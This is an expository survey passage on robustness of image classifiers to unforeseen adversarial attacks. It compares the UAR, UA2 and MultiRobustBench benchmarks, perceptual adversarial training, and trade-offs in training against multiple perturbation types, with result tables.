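In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and ran eight attacks on each. Two of the attacks, L-infinity and L2, are meant for training. The other six make up the benchmark score, which is valid only if they are kept out of training. One is an L1 attack. Elastic bends the image much as stAdv does, but limits the size of the displacements and then smooths them with a Gaussian filter. JPEG changes the frequency coefficients of the compressed image. Fog, Snow and Gabor cover parts of the image with fog, snowflakes or striped noise, and follow the gradient to find the most harmful pattern.

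These attacks have no common unit, since nobody can say how many snowflakes equal 8/255. Kang and colleagues measure an attack's strength by how well networks trained against that same attack cope with it. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that such training achieves against attack A at size ε. They choose six sizes per attack so that these accuracies fall off roughly as they do for L-infinity. A network's score for one attack is then

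UAR(A) = 100 × Σ_k Acc(A, ε_k) / Σ_k ATA(A, ε_k)

For Elastic, the six reference accuracies are 85.9, 83.2, 78.1, 75.6, 57.0 and 22.5, which add up to 402.3. A network with accuracies of 80%, 70%, 40%, 10%, 1% and 0% has a total of 201, so its UAR is 50. The benchmark score, mUAR, is the average UAR over the six attacks.

One L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes but failed at large ones, so testing only one small size would have been misleading. People can see the largest perturbations, so mUAR measures robustness to visible changes as well as imperceptible ones. Each attack targets a randomly chosen wrong class.

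### L2 training against L-infinity training

The table gives some of Kang and colleagues' scores. The L2 radii are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 2,400 is enough to change every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by about six levels.

| Training | L-infinity score | L2 score | Six held-out attacks (mUAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
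| L-infinity, 8/255 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 1,200 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Robustness inside the L-infinity ball carries over to the other attacks at first. Training at 4/255 triples the score on the held-out attacks. Increasing the training limit to 16/255 raises the L-infinity score by another 17 points but lowers the held-out score by almost five. An evaluator who looks only at L-infinity would prefer the 16/255 network to the best L2-trained one because it scores 9.5 points higher, but it scores 13.2 points lower on the wider benchmark. Even the L2-trained network falls far short of the scores above 80 that networks reach against the attack they trained on.

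In a later version of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark for the full ImageNet dataset. They wrote 19 attacks outside the Lp balls and chose eight for the main score. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the earlier version. Among the new attacks, Wood overlays rings that look like wood grain, and Glitch shifts the colours within horizontal bars. Every attack still searches with PGD, but it optimizes the attack's own parameters instead of the pixels, which changes the set of images it can produce.

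The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that this strength preserves what the image depicts. The next table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Network | No attack | L-infinity, 4/255 | UA2 | Elastic | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 6.9 |
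| ResNet-50, L2 training at radius 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 39.7 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity training at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 52.6 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge, no adversarial training | 86.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 42.6 | 14.3 |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that L2 training generalises better than L-infinity training and recommend it as the baseline. On ResNet-50, that advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity network averages 10.4% and the L2 network 10.2%, and the two score almost the same on Elastic, the only one of the eight attacks that moves pixels smoothly. Replacing JPEG with a different attack could have reversed the recommendation. On CIFAR-10, L2 training scores 45.8% and L-infinity training 41.5%, but both scored about 51% when the researchers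 used smaller radii and trained on a thousand times as many images, generated by a diffusion model.

ConvNeXt-V2-huge, a large network without adversarial training, gets no image right under the L-infinity attack, yet it beats every adversarially trained network in the table on Elastic. It is also larger and more accurate on unaltered images than those networks, so its result can't be attributed to any one cause. Adversarial training still helps when the network design is the same. It raises ResNet-50's accuracy under Elastic from 4.4% to about 12%, but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points or more.

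Some methods that take less compute also help. In the original benchmark, the data augmentation method AugMix raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score on Elastic from 24.9 to 38.8, and its mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2, without lowering accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, adding the augmentation method PixMix to L-infinity training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4%.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three kinds stay in L1, L2 and L-infinity balls and use targeted Auto-PGD and FAB, two attacks from AutoAttack. The others are stAdv, Elastic, two JPEG attacks, the colour attack ReColor, and a pair of attacks limited by visual similarity.

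They add a limit on the flow to stAdv, which originally had none, and raise it in steps of 0.005 up to 0.1. If coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image, 0.1 is 1.6 pixels, the limit that Jordan and colleagues also used. For each image, they use a binary search to find the smallest strength at which the network fails.

Like Kang and colleagues, they compare each accuracy with that of a network trained on the attack in question, here a small ResNet-18. For an attack P, at one strength, the ratio is

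r(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc\*(P)

where acc\* is the specialist's accuracy. The leaderboard has two rankings, one by the average of r over all the attacks and one by its minimum. Suppose a network keeps 60% accuracy where the specialist keeps 75%, and 5% where the specialist keeps 50%. Its ratios are 80 and 10, so its average score is 45 and its worst-case score is 10.

The top network in the average ranking, with 67.76, was trained on all three Lp attacks and on additional data. A network that Rebuffi and colleagues trained only on L2 attacks came second with 65.44. Their L-infinity network came seventh, although Dai and colleagues describe this method as the top performer on RobustBench at the time. The L2 lead that Kang and colleagues found therefore also appears with other networks, another dataset and a partly different set of attacks.

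The worst-case scores are all close to zero, and the best is 3.30. Since no specialist exceeds 100% accuracy, the network with that score classifies at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack, while random guessing among ten classes would get 10%. The three networks with the best worst-case scores classify only about 72% of unaltered images correctly, the lowest figures on the leaderboard. But a minimum over 180 attacks depends on a single entry, often the strongest setting of the hardest attack, so these scores are a poor measure of a network's accuracy under milder changes.

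Spatial attacks were the hardest to resist. Averaged over each attack's 20 strengths, the best ratio was 38.48 for Elastic and 50.35 for stAdv. The L-infinity network that placed seventh in the average ranking did best on Elastic, ahead of its L2 counterpart, and a perceptually trained network in sixth place did best on stAdv. Both the average ranking and the L-infinity leaderboard would therefore mislead someone choosing a network to withstand spatial attacks.

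More training data does not reliably help with these attacks. When Dai and colleagues added a million generated images to the training set of a small perceptually trained network, its average score improved, but its worst-case scores on stAdv and ReColor fell. Larger ResNets also did worse on average than smaller ones, although larger networks usually do better against attacks inside an Lp ball.

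The leaderboard's second measure, the stability constant, is meant to catch sudden drops in accuracy. For pairs of attacks that are nearly equally difficult, one from the network's training and one from the benchmark, it divides the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty. Lower scores are better. Rebuffi and colleagues' L2 network scores 458 and their L-infinity network 2,057. If both differences are in percentage points, a score above 2,000 requires a pair whose difficulties are less than 0.05 points apart. A difference that small could easily be noise, so the constant is weaker evidence than the accuracies.

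Dai and colleagues tried transformations that rotate, shift, stretch or shear the whole image, but left them out of the ranking because they proved much weaker than stAdv. However, they searched for these transformations with PGD, which had done badly compared with grid search in the study by Engstrom and colleagues. They also let the entries of the transformation matrix change by less than 0.1, which limits a pure rotation to about 6° instead of 30°. The apparent weakness may be due to the search method and the limit as much as to the type of transformation.

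### Training against perceptual distance

The sixth-placed network came from an attempt to cover all these kinds of change with a single limit. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, want the attacker's set to contain every image that a person can't tell from the original. No formula for human perception exists, so they use LPIPS, the similarity measure that also limited the smooth attack on DiffPure. To compare two images, they pass both through a neural network, scale the activations at every position of every layer to length 1, divide by the square root of the layer's size, and join the results into one long vector φ. The distance is

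d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

In a study with viewers recruited online, this distance agreed well with how noticeable people found seven kinds of attack, including spatial ones.

Attacking inside such a set is harder than inside an Lp ball, because the boundary is itself defined by a neural network. Laidlaw and colleagues adapt both of the classic approaches. Their version of PGD has to find the small step δ that raises the loss most for a given change in φ. With J for the matrix of derivatives of φ, J⁺ for its pseudoinverse, g for the gradient of the loss and η for the step size, that step is

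δ = η · (JᵀJ)⁻¹ g / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ g‖

In effect, it favours directions that raise the loss a lot but change the activations little. Computing it exactly takes too long, so they approximate it, and they also approximate the projection back into the set.

The other attack, LPA, follows Carlini and Wagner. It maximises the margin loss minus a penalty for leaving the allowed set:

max_{i≠y} z_i(x′) − z_y(x′) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε )

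The penalty is zero up to the limit ε, and the attack adjusts λ the same way Carlini and Wagner adjusted c. LPA was the strongest attack in the study at a given level of visibility. On ImageNet-100, it reduced the most robust network's accuracy to 2.4%.

Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of LPA to generate its examples. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet-100 against five attacks (L-infinity, L2, JPEG, stAdv and recolouring), counting an image as robust only if all five failed. The perceptually trained network kept 32.5% accuracy without having trained on any of the five attacks. The L2-trained network kept 12.3% and the L-infinity-trained network 0.5%.

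These figures are for the union of the attacks. One attack that breaks every image reduces a union score to zero, but lowers an average over eight attacks by at most 12.5 points. In Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark, which averages over eight attacks, perceptual training scored only 3.6 points higher than the best Lp training on a 100-class subset (26.2% against 22.6%). Another method, which penalises variation in the network's higher-level features, raised the score to 29.5%.

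On stAdv alone, perceptual training is the best of the 16 entries in MultiRobustBench, but its accuracy is on average about half that of networks trained on stAdv (a ratio of 50.35).

### Conflicts between kinds of robustness

If no single limit covers every kind of perturbation, a developer can train a model on several attacks at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies the trade-offs in theory and in experiments. A small example shows how robustness to pixel changes can prevent a model from being robust to movement, and vice versa.

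Suppose every picture consists of one white dot on a plain grey background. In class A, the dot is one pixel left of centre and the background has a brightness of 0.52. In class B, the dot is one pixel right of centre and the background has a brightness of 0.48. Darkening the background of a class A picture by 0.04 gives the same picture as shifting a class B picture two pixels to the left. A classifier that uses only the dot's position gets every picture right under darkening, and one that uses only the brightness does so under shifting. But if the attacker can choose either change, the classifier must give the shared picture one label, which is wrong for one of the classes. With equally many pictures of each class, its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 50%.

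Photographs contain other cues, such as an object's shape, and some of these cues survive both attacks. The example therefore shows that a conflict is possible, but not how large it is in practice.

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several attacks. Both run every attack on every training image, but one minimises the average loss and the other minimises the largest. Madaan and colleagues later reduced the work by picking one attack at random for each image. Maini and colleagues combined the attacks more closely by choosing, at every PGD step, whichever norm's update raises the loss most.

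Kang and colleagues used the largest-loss version to train networks on L-infinity and Elastic attacks together. The table compares these networks' UAR scores with those of networks trained on one attack at the same size.

| Sizes in training (L-infinity, Elastic) | L-infinity score: trained on it alone → jointly | Elastic score: trained on it alone → jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255, 2 | 72 → 68 | 68 → 63 |
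| 8/255, 4 | 83 → 35 | 81 → 65 |
| 16/255, 8 | 89 → 69 | 91 → 43 |

At the smallest sizes, joint training lowers the score on each attack by four or five points, which seems acceptable, since training on Elastic alone leaves the L-infinity score at 37. At larger sizes the loss is severe but erratic. The middle network's L-infinity score is no better than that of a network trained on Elastic alone, while the network trained at still larger sizes scores 69. A true conflict between the two goals would hardly appear at one size and disappear at a larger one, so some of the loss probably reflects training that went wrong.

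Combining L-infinity with L2 caused no such damage, but it raised mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9 for twice the computation. Kaufmann and colleagues are more hopeful about training on several Lp attacks. They report that Madaan and colleagues' method reaches a UA2 of 51.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.4% for the best network trained on a single Lp attack. The gain looks inflated, because an L2-trained network elsewhere in the same paper reaches 45.8%.

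Scores for jointly trained networks also depend on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for adversarial examples. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Tramèr and Boneh mention no restarts for some of their networks, whose accuracies might fall if the attack were repeated from several random starting points.

### Which claims an outside attack can refute

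Researchers disagree about what a failure outside the ball means for a published result. Some judge it by what real attackers would do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that security research on a set of attacker rules must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. Kang and colleagues cite advertisers who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers. These advertisers need their ads to stay readable, but they have no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value. On this view, a high L-infinity score measures robustness under a limit that few attackers have to observe.

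The other group, like Carlini and colleagues in their 2019 guidelines, judges a defence by its paper's claims, and doesn't count an attack outside the stated limits as a break. A fixed ball also makes results comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) describes how researchers kept testing new attacks on the same few public networks, and says some attacks may have overfitted to them. It offers more than 80 networks for use under common rules. Work on several kinds of attack long lacked such rules. Dai and colleagues complain that each earlier paper chose its own small set of attacks and strengths, which made the defences hard to compare.

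The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different wordings.

| Claim in the paper | Stronger attack inside the 8/255 ball | Successful attack with bent or rotated images |
|---|---|---|
| "60% robust accuracy at L-infinity 8/255" | Refutes the figure if accuracy falls below 60% | Leaves the figure as it is |
| "More robust than method B", with no ball named | Refutes it if the order changes | Refutes it if the order changes |
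| "Robust to imperceptible changes" | Counts against it | Counts against it if people don't notice the movement |
| "Safe to use in an ad blocker" | Counts against it if an advertiser could make the change | Counts against it if an advertiser could make the change |

The argument from real attackers doesn't bear on whether the first claim is true, only on whether the figure is worth knowing. A paper that claims general robustness in its abstract is still open to criticism, even if its experiments specify a ball. Spatial tests need a motivating example too. A 30° rotation is a realistic threat to a filter for uploaded pictures, but less so to a scanner that holds each document straight.

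Omitting the type of perturbation does the most harm in comparisons between networks. In Kaufmann and colleagues' results, the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 is more robust than ConvNeXt-V2-huge when the attacker changes pixel values by up to 4/255 (38.9% to 0.0%), but less robust when the attacker bends the image (11.8% to 42.5%).
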